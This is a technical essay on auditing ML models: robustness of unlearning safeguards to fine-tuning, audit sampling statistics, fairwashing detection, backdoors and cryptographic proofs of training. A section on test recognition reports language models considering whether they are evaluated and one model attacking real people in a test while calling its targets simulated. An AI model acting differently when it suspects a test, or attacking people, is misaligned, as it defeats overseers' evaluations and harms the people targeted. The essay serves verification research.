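A relearning test is harder to satisfy than a fixed formula, because the verifier's training run starts from the finished weights and searches for whatever is left in them. But a developer can simulate such runs during training. The aim is then to keep the statistic S low after an attack a as well as before it:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, E_a\big[S(a(\theta))\big],$$

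where a(θ) is the model after the simulated attack. Developers of open-weight models have a good reason to want this, since anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) introduced a method of this kind called TAR. It first scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous material, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper reported that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 attackers. A related defence, RepNoise, pushes the representations of harmful questions toward random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

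Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated these tests on the released models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the original code, data and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. The original code did not shuffle them, so every run of the original test was identical. For both defences, trying different random seeds was enough to make some attacks succeed. Other small changes also weakened the defences, including different training software, slightly different fine-tuning settings and a new prompt format.

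Both groups of developers had limited their claims to fine-tuning attacks, and RepNoise's developers warned that high learning rates could break the defence. But Qi and colleagues kept their attacks mostly within these limits, and some still succeeded. They also say that accuracy on WMDP, the usual multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, is sometimes unrelated to whether a model has really unlearned a topic.

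A model can also resist relearning because it no longer works. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned 11 models for 500 steps on hazardous biology and tested them every 100 steps. They multiplied each model's error rate on WMDP's biology questions by its accuracy on general questions, then summed the products over the run. A model that resists relearning for 400 steps therefore scores higher than one that stops resisting at step 50, even if both have the same results at the end.

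The TAR model came last, with a score of 0.145. Its error rate on the biology questions averaged 92%, above the 75% expected from guessing among four options, and its general accuracy averaged 14%. The model was evidently failing to give usable answers to questions of any kind, so its high error rate on biology is not good evidence of safety. The best of the three defended models scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for a similar model without a defence. With 100 questions per test, that difference could easily be noise.

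Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that the most robust unlearning method they tested, plain gradient ascent, left the model with almost no general ability.

*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and concluded that current defences added during alignment training are largely unsuccessful.

### Distillation and filtered training data

Two other approaches try to produce final weights that never contained the knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) starts with a model whose knowledge has been suppressed and trains a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, so knowledge that stays hidden in the old model's weights should not carry over. The tests compared how fast the distilled model, the suppressed model and a model trained on filtered data relearned the material. As the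 title indicates, distillation made the unlearning more robust.

This method also takes a lot of compute, because the new model trained for as many steps as the original did in pretraining. A developer who could identify the unwanted data might instead retrain from scratch without it, with about as much compute.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this at a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that might teach hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed.

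| Safeguard | Relearning it faced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safeguards added after pretraining | Several hundred steps or fewer | Attackers consistently removed them |
| TAR | 5,000 steps claimed | Failed in some 1,000-step runs with new seeds or settings |
| RepNoise | 10,000 examples claimed | Failed in some runs with reshuffled data |
| Distillation | Up to 500 steps, on models of up to 500 million parameters | More resistant than suppression alone |
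| Filtered pretraining data | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Still resistant |

Even harmless fine-tuning can undo a safeguard that only suppresses knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. It quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while models trained on filtered data showed no more harmful knowledge than before.

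Filtering removes knowledge, but the model can still use that knowledge if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

### What a failed recovery attempt is worth

These experiments suggest using the cost of recovery itself as a statistic. Let c_a(θ) be the amount of training that attack a needs to bring the removed knowledge back to some set level. The recovery cost over a class A of attacks is

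$$C_A(\theta) = \min_{a \in A} c_a(\theta).$$

A successful attack proves that undoing the unlearning takes no more effort than the attacker used, but a failed one shows only that this attack, with these resources, was not enough. TAR's figure of 5,000 steps had to be lowered after other people tried to break it.

Qi and colleagues suggest stating the limits of a test, as the makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a model would specify the attacker's data, computing budget, number of attempts and permitted methods.

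The training budget for a relearning test should be no larger than what it takes to teach the material to a retain model. Beyond that point, an attacker is teaching the model new facts, which no unlearning method can be expected to prevent. If the unlearned model needs 100 steps to learn the material and the retain model needs 5,000, the unlearned model still had the knowledge. If both need about 5,000, the test has found no remaining knowledge.

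Most tests are far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack. One pass through TOFU's 400 forget questions, in batches of 32, takes only 13 steps. That is useful for comparing measures, but a model that passes might still reveal the facts at step 50. The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. It used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what the model had seen in pretraining. A determined attacker could spend much more, so even this null result is limited evidence that the model would resist attack.

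The number of attempts matters as well as their length. Suppose each attack run with a new random seed succeeds with probability p. If five runs fail, a verifier can rule out only values of p above 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out values above 5% takes 59 failed runs. Even at p = 5%, an attacker who can try ten times would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. These figures assume that the runs differ only by chance. If the developer trained against the verifier's kind of attack, the verifier should spend part of the budget on other kinds.

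A null result also needs two controls. The same attack should recover the knowledge from a model that is known to merely suppress it, because otherwise the attack may just be weak. O'Brien and colleagues had such a comparison, since their attacks worked far better on the models protected only by circuit breaking. The verifier should also check that the model can still learn something harmless, because a model that can't learn anything will pass every relearning test. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* includes such a check, in which TAR models were trained on economics texts and kept their safeguard, and it concludes that the models could still learn. But in Dahlgren and Muhamed's results, the TAR model's general accuracy collapsed during the attack, which suggests that a verifier should repeat the check at that point.

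## How should an audit choose its test data?

Relearning tests and membership attacks use a sample of questions or records, and the results are informative about the rest only if the developer has not fitted the model to that sample. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 10% of the questions in a large pool, and the verifier always tests it on the same 3,000 questions from that pool. A developer who has the list can train the model to answer those 3,000 safely. The verifier then finds no failures, although the failure rate on the rest of the pool may still be close to 10%.

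A developer can exploit an audit's choice of test data without stealing the list of test items. A lender that selects the loan decisions for an audit can leave out the worst ones. A developer can easily predict the data if the verifier uses a public benchmark, such as TOFU's 400 questions about the authors a model is meant to forget. If the verifier keeps the data secret but reuses them, the developer can learn about them from earlier results.

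### Commit first, then sample

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that results on held-out data are valid when the model is independent of those data. A verifier can ensure this independence by drawing the test data at random only after the developer has committed to a model.

The developer can commit without revealing the model by publishing a hash of its weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and with a secure hash function, finding another file with the same number is infeasible. After the audit, anyone with access to the weights can recompute the hash and confirm that the released model is the one the verifier tested.

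The commitment has to cover everything that affects the answers, including the system prompt and any filters. Otherwise the developer could add a filter after seeing the tests. The verifier also has to count commitments, because a developer could publish hashes of 100 models and present only the best one. The draw of test questions must be unpredictable. A public lottery held after the commitment would work, and it would also show the developer that the verifier did not pick the hardest questions.

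A hash only identifies a file. A customer cannot use it to tell which model is answering behind an API, and an auditor cannot use it to check how the developer trained the model. Checking the training requires training records or cryptographic proofs.

### How many tests are enough?

With the model fixed, each random test is an independent trial. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

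$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is about e^(-pn), which falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, or about 3. A verifier who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. That may still be too high, because a model that answers ten million questions a day at that rate would fail 10,000 times daily. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

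Other rates, such as the share of loans a model approves, may be nowhere near zero. For these the verifier can use Hoeffding's inequality. Setting its bound on the chance of an error of τ or more, 2exp(−2τ²n), to 5% with τ = 0.02 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.02^2} \approx 4{,}600.$$

| What the verifier wants to show, at 95% confidence | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1%, if no test fails | 300 |
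| Failure rate below 0.1%, if no test fails | 3,000 |
| Failure rate below 0.001%, if no test fails | 300,000 |
| Any rate to within 0.02 | 4,600 |
| Any rate to within 0.01 | 18,400 |
| Gap between two groups' rates to within 0.02 | 9,200 per group |

These figures assume that the questions are drawn independently. Ten rewordings of each of 300 questions are worth closer to 300 tests than to 3,000. The limits also apply only to the pool from which the verifier draws. If a developer has trained a model to misbehave when it reads a secret phrase, random questions will almost never contain the phrase, so the model will pass.

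### The cost of asking again

Developers often return with a revised model after a failed audit, and new tests are expensive. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the textbook advice as collecting fresh data whenever a procedure depends on the existing data. A verifier with 10,000 examples and 1,000 questions could follow this advice by dividing up the examples, but would have only ten for each question.

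Reusing test data adds little error if the verifier fixes all k questions in advance. As with the N discriminators in the GAN proof, the chance that at least one average is off by more than a given amount is at most k times the chance for a single question. The error is then of order √(ln k / n), or about 0.03 for 1,000 questions and 10,000 examples.

This argument fails when each question depends on earlier answers. An average over n samples has a chance error of order 1/√n, and each answer reveals the direction of that error. Someone who uses those directions to choose later questions can make the errors from k answers add up to one of order √(k/n), or about 0.3 in the same example. Feldman and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give this as the worst case for yes-or-no predictions.

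Honest analysts can make the same mistake. Dwork and colleagues simulated an honest analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had a random label and 10,000 attributes that were pure noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It was right on more than 63% of the held-out cases, even though the analyst had used them only once before, to choose the attributes.

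How often this happens in practice is less clear. Entrants in Kaggle's machine learning competitions see their scores on one test set many times before a final evaluation on another. Dwork and colleagues report that comparing the two sets of scores frequently reveals significant overfitting. Feldman and Hardt, however, find little concrete evidence of it in popular benchmarks with many classes, and they prove that the worst case is milder when there are more classes. But a developer facing an audit has more reason to exploit a test set than most benchmark researchers do, so a verifier should plan for the worst case.

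### A holdout set that answers less precisely

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* limits what each answer reveals about the test data. To use it in an audit, the developer and the verifier each average the same quantity, the developer over its own data and the verifier over a hidden holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the verifier returns the developer's figure, and the developer learns only that it was about right. If they differ by more, the verifier returns the holdout average with noise added. After a fixed number of these larger differences, the verifier stops answering.

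The guarantee comes from differential privacy. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, so the answers don't reveal enough about the sample for anyone to fit a model to it. In the simulation with random labels, this method, called Thresholdout, prevented the overfitting with a threshold of 0.04.

The number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, provided that few of them draw on the budget. But the constants in the guarantee are large. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1 and a budget of one, Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.7 million holdout examples. Their simulation used 10,000, with settings the proof does not cover. A hostile developer can also exhaust the budget on purpose, after which the verifier needs new data anyway.

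A simpler method works for pass-or-fail audits, provided the developer never finds out which tests a model failed. Suppose the verifier replies only "fail" to each bad result and stops at the first pass. By the twentieth attempt, the developer has received nineteen identical replies, so it could have planned all twenty models in advance. The chance that some bad model passes is then at most 20 times the chance for a single one. Keeping the total at 5% takes ln(20/0.05)/0.001, or about 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000, and the verifier can use the same 6,000 every time. SparseValidate, another algorithm in the paper, relies on the same kind of counting.

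### Comparing the audit interface with what users see

Fairness auditors of online platforms usually cannot ask a platform to commit to particular weights. They query an interface the platform built for them, and the platform decides which model answers. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor with only this source cannot detect a fair substitute model. The substitute's answers are exactly what a fair platform would give, so more queries do not help.

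They add a second source that the platform does not tailor to the auditor, such as the website that ordinary users see. The auditor then counts mismatches between the two. Even an honest platform will produce some, because the sources record different things. A recruitment platform's audit interface may have a field for gender where the public form has only a first name. In the experiment, guessing gender from first names was right 94.2% of the time, so 5.8% of an honest platform's answers would appear not to match. If the platform has altered a share γ of the checked answers, the mismatch rate becomes

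$$0.942\,\gamma + 0.058\,(1-\gamma).$$

With 127 checks, an honest platform averages about 7 mismatches. An auditor who reports manipulation at 13 or more will wrongly accuse an honest platform only 3% of the time.

The detection guarantee holds because a platform has to alter many answers to turn a clear failure into a pass. The experiment used a model that predicted high incomes for women at only 24% of the rate for men, while the rule required 80%. For example, a platform that approves 50% of men and 12% of women has to report approvals for 40% of women, so it must reverse 28 of every 88 rejections. That is 32%, the same share as in the experiment. If the auditor makes enough checks to detect manipulation at this rate, the platform cannot reliably pass both the 80% rule and the manipulation checks.

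Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report a 70% chance of detection when 127 of 750 queries are checks, and 100% with about 340 checks. Their own formula gives a higher chance than 70%. If 32% of the checked answers were false, the auditor would expect about 43 mismatches and would almost certainly detect the manipulation. The reported chance may be lower because the platform altered only answers about women, so fewer of the checked answers were false.

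Milder violations are harder to catch. A platform that approves 50% of men and 38% of women has to reverse only 2 of every 62 rejections of women, or about 3%. Even if all 127 checks concern women the platform would have rejected, the auditor detects the manipulation only about 30% of the time. The paper's general formula for the smallest manipulation a platform needs does not capture this, because as printed it gives a negative number for any approval rate below 100%.

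The method also assumes that the platform does not recognize the auditor among its ordinary users, and that the auditor measures the accuracy of the gender guesses from independent data, such as a census. If the platform supplied that accuracy figure, it could claim 66%, and 43 mismatches in 127 checks would look normal.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also pass an audit honestly and then deploy a different model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do if the new model has to agree with the old one only on the audited cases. They measure unfairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. Let N be the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, namely rejected people in the favoured group and approved people in the other. If the auditor can check B people and the larger group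 has s_max members, the company can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}.$$

For example, a model might approve 60% of one group of 1,000 people and 50% of another. The company could widen the gap by approving the 400 rejected people in the first group and rejecting the 500 approved people in the second, so N is 900. If the auditor checks 200 of these 900, the company can still reverse the other 700 decisions, which increases the gap from 10 percentage points to 80. A random sample of 200 from all 2,000 people does worse, because it contains only 90 of the 900 on average.

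A representative audit sample also protects fewer of these decisions. If the auditor must check equal numbers from both groups, and the gap in the sample must be within 2 points of the true gap, at most 112 of the 200 people in the sample can come from the 900. The company can then widen the gap by at least 79 points instead of 70.

These bounds assume a company with unlimited capacity, which can change any unaudited decision without affecting the others. Verma and colleagues found less manipulation when they restricted the company to logistic regression or neural networks. Larger audits reduced manipulation further but did not eliminate it.

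A binding commitment would rule out the switch. An auditor who cannot enforce one can ask the company for a sealed list of all its decisions before the audit, and return later with fresh cases. In the example, the company changed 700 of 2,000 decisions. If the auditor drew ten people at random after deployment, at least one would have a changed decision about 99% of the time, provided the company did not recognize the check.

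### Models that recognize a test

The developer may not have to arrange special treatment for auditors, because a language model can itself detect a test. A commitment and a random draw do not prevent this. A clean audit is evidence about real use only if the model behaves no worse in use than in tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

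A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily act on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, in which Anthropic looks in a model's internal activations for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

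Bad behaviour in a test still counts against a model that suspects the test is a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an earlier model that had attempted a cyberattack on real people during an AISI test. In reruns, it often reasoned without valid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

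Clean results lose value when a model considers that it might be in a test. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly in every such run and behaves as it would in real use only in the rest. If the model considers this in 96% of 3,000 clean runs, only the other 120 are informative about real use, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

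## What can training records show that tests of a finished model cannot?

A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, but that doesn't change its training history. A verifier can therefore ask for evidence of how the developer trained the model. This evidence can also answer some questions that the finished weights cannot.

### One set of weights, two possible histories

Suppose a hospital holds two identical patient records and trains a model on only one of them. Training on the other would have produced the same weights, so no one can tell from the weights which record the hospital used.

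*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends this argument to records that differ. A training step changes the weights by an average over a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. The same weights can therefore arise with or without a given example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot prove unlearning by showing that its model is close to a retrained one. They treat unlearning as a property of the procedure that produced the weights.

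*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites arguments that membership inference can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a specific record was in the training data. It recommends that trainers commit to their data and training steps in advance. Tests of the finished model are still informative about whether it reveals a patient's record, which may matter more to her than whether the developer used it.

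### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's output when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove two theorems about backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

One theorem shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This holds even for a verifier who can query both models, so carefully chosen queries fail as well as random ones.

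In the other theorem, the verifier has the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer reports using. Even then, no efficient test can tell a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units, so it does not apply to language models trained in the usual way. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and the proof for the networks assumes that it is hard to detect a sparse pattern in noisy data.

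*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a defender can reconstruct a backdoor's secret rule if the rule entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The defender needs the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Reconstruction is possible because the training procedure already provides a way to learn the rule from such labels. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But a verifier who doesn't know that a backdoor exists may have no labelled examples of its trigger.

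In Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Training records therefore have to cover the random numbers too. The verifier could supply them, or several parties could generate them jointly.

### Replaying a training run

The simplest training record is a log of checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the batch used at each step, and the settings. In *proof of learning*, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, a verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next step and compares the result with the log. A match shows that the recorded step leads from one checkpoint to the next. The verifier needs access to the data and weights, and the log has to start from random weights that the developer did not choose. Otherwise, data that the log omits could already have influenced the starting weights.

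In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone replay any step and get exactly the same numbers. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 H100 processors, and reproducibility made it about five times as expensive as optimized ordinary training. A single H100 would need roughly three years to replay the whole run, so the developers propose dividing the steps among many auditors.

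An auditor who can replay only a sample should draw it after the developer has committed to the log. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about

$$\Big(1-\frac{s}{N}\Big)^k.$$

Open-1B's run had 80,957 steps.

| False steps in the log | Steps to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76,900 |
| 10 | 21,000 |
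| 100 | 2,400 |
| 810 (1% of the run) | 300 |

Sampling is good at catching a developer who skipped much of the work but poor at catching a backdoor, which Donaghy and colleagues note may need only a few data points. A typical step of their training run contained 1,152 sequences of text, so those points could all fit in one step.

An auditor can try to improve the chance of catching an altered step by checking suspicious steps first. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) ranks steps by how unusual the reported loss change and weight update are, then samples more heavily from the top of the list. In short fine-tuning runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, the top group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method cut auditing time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate settings. When the skipped updates all fell outside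 the top group, it took 38% longer than uniform sampling.

A developer can also manipulate the reported losses. An auditor who replays a falsely reported step will expose it, but the developer can make the reports look smooth so that the auditor doesn't select that step. Xia and colleagues therefore draw part of the sample from all remaining steps. Their time savings depend on sample sizes that they chose knowing which steps were false, which a real auditor would not know.

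### How exactly should a replay match?

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, so a replay of the training may not match the log exactly even if the developer was honest.

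*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured the distance between logged and recomputed weights after one training step on small models. With standard precision and the same hardware, the distance was at most about 0.000001. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it reached 0.0006. Known ways of falsifying the batches in a log usually produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than those in honest logs, so a carefully chosen tolerance would catch them. In some bfloat16 runs, however, the two were about the same size.

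The tolerance is hard to set when the verifier and developer use different hardware. Suliman and colleagues describe a verifier who measures honest errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own processor and uses that as the limit. An honest developer using a different processor could produce errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail the check.

Where exact replay is possible, verifiers don't need to set a tolerance, so any mismatch counts against the developer. Open-1B achieves exact replay across different kinds of processor by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the random number generator. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

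### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it is running. An auditor who trusts the chip and its manufacturer can check that the agreed training program ran, without seeing the data.

Few processors suitable for large-scale training fully support trusted execution environments (TEEs). According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's recent B200 does, the older H100 and H200 have slower, partial support, and the A100 has none. Training language models entirely in a protected CPU took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary GPU training with differential privacy.

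Ge and colleagues instead let unprotected GPUs do the heavy calculations while the protected CPU keeps the model, adds the privacy noise and recomputes a random sample of the GPUs' work. This increased training time by 4.4% to 14.9%. The sampling catches frequent cheating with high probability, but it may miss cheating limited to fewer than about 50 steps, under 1% of each language model run. In the attacks they tried, so few false steps gave the developer little or no gain in performance and caused no measurable extra leakage. They acknowledge that other attacks might do better.

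The CPU and GPUs round differently, so this system has to allow small errors, which can add up. If each of 10,000 steps is off by 10⁻⁶ in a random direction, the total error is typically about 10⁻⁴, but a developer who makes all the errors point the same way can raise it to 10⁻². Ge and colleagues therefore limit both the size of each discrepancy found in checked steps and the running total.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

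A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. If the proof is also succinct, checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. The verifier has to trust the cryptography rather than a chip, and has to check that the proof covers every relevant part of the training.

Training is much harder to prove than a single model answer because it is long, it is often random, and each step depends on earlier ones (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training run contained would take 2.3 years, even if each step were no larger than VGG-11's.

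Fine-tuning can take less computation to prove than full training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produces proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters, covering the model's calculations, the gradients and the weight updates. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The proof therefore doesn't cover how the original weights were produced, and they could already contain a backdoor.

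In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks test sequences, and the developer proves the model's score on them instead of proving how it was trained. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds and checking takes less than half a second. The method keeps the weights private, but it still tests only the finished model, so it cannot show how the weights arose or rule out an undetectable backdoor.

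A developer can also prove claims about its training data. With ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request further proofs about the data and weights, for example that the data does not contain a certain document.

### When the process implies the property

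Unlearning records can pass a check even though the model still contains the information it was supposed to forget. Proving that a process took place helps only if the process implies the property the verifier cares about. Even a perfect proof that a developer ran an approximate unlearning method would not show that the knowledge is gone, because with several such methods the knowledge returns when the model is quantized or briefly retrained.

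Retraining without the record, by contrast, produces a model that doesn't depend on it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes SISA, a version of retraining that needs less computation. SISA divides the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so with 20 equal parts, removing a record requires retraining only one of the 20 models. A proof that the developer followed this procedure would establish that the new system doesn't depend on the record, provided no copy of it remains in the data.

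A log of the retraining is weaker evidence than such a proof, since the developer has the original log and might adapt it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs designed to resist two known ways of adapting a log. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives some reason to think this kind of forgery is difficult, because it shows mathematically that only a small share of possible data points would produce nearly the same update as a given one. That analysis covers a single training step, and the paper leaves changes spread over several steps to future work.

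Differential privacy is the clearest case in which the training process implies the property, because the limit on leakage follows from the training algorithm. Verifying it also requires evidence about that process. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a training service can provide no differential privacy guarantee and still pass every efficient audit that submits datasets and examines the returned models. Like Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem, this result assumes secure digital signatures.

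The Confidential-DPproof system lets a developer prove that it trained a model with DP-SGD. *PAC to the Future* (2026) explains that the auditor can check this without seeing the data or the model. Bell and colleagues report that the process took about 100 hours for a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their method takes three hours on a laptop.

Their method saves time by checking the solution instead of every step that led to it. Training proceeds in phases, and in each phase the developer minimizes the average loss on n records plus a penalty for moving away from the starting weights w₀:

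$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(w, x_j) + \frac{1}{\eta n}\,\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose no record's gradient is ever longer than L. Replacing one record then changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n. The penalty's gradient grows by 2/(ηn) for each unit of distance, so for a convex loss the minimum can move by at most

$$\frac{2L/n}{2/(\eta n)} = \eta L.$$

Noise proportional to ηL can therefore hide any single record. The verifier has to check that the noise is correct and that the gradient at the developer's solution is nearly zero. The gradient check requires computing one gradient per record, and it doesn't matter how the developer found the solution. The argument holds only for a convex loss, so it covers logistic regression but not neural networks. For neural networks, the developer still has to prove the individual training steps or rely on trusted hardware.

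A complete training record can establish facts that other evidence relies on, for example that the developer never used a certain probe as a training signal or that certain documents were not in the training data. For the probe, the record should also cover abandoned runs, because a developer could train several models and use the probe to choose one. The record cannot establish that a language model is honest, because no known training process guarantees honesty.

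### Is the recorded model the one in use?

Even after a fully verified training run, the developer may deploy a different model. Someone who has the deployed weights can compare their hash with the final hash in the training record. An API customer doesn't have the weights and needs a separate check for each answer, such as a cryptographic proof or a signed statement from trusted hardware that the recorded model produced it.

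Small conversions between training and deployment can matter too. Liang and colleagues' proofs apply to a copy of the model with weights rounded to integers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation to prove. As with quantization, a result for one version may not hold for the other. The record should include every conversion and any later fine-tuning, and the proof or test should use the version that customers receive.
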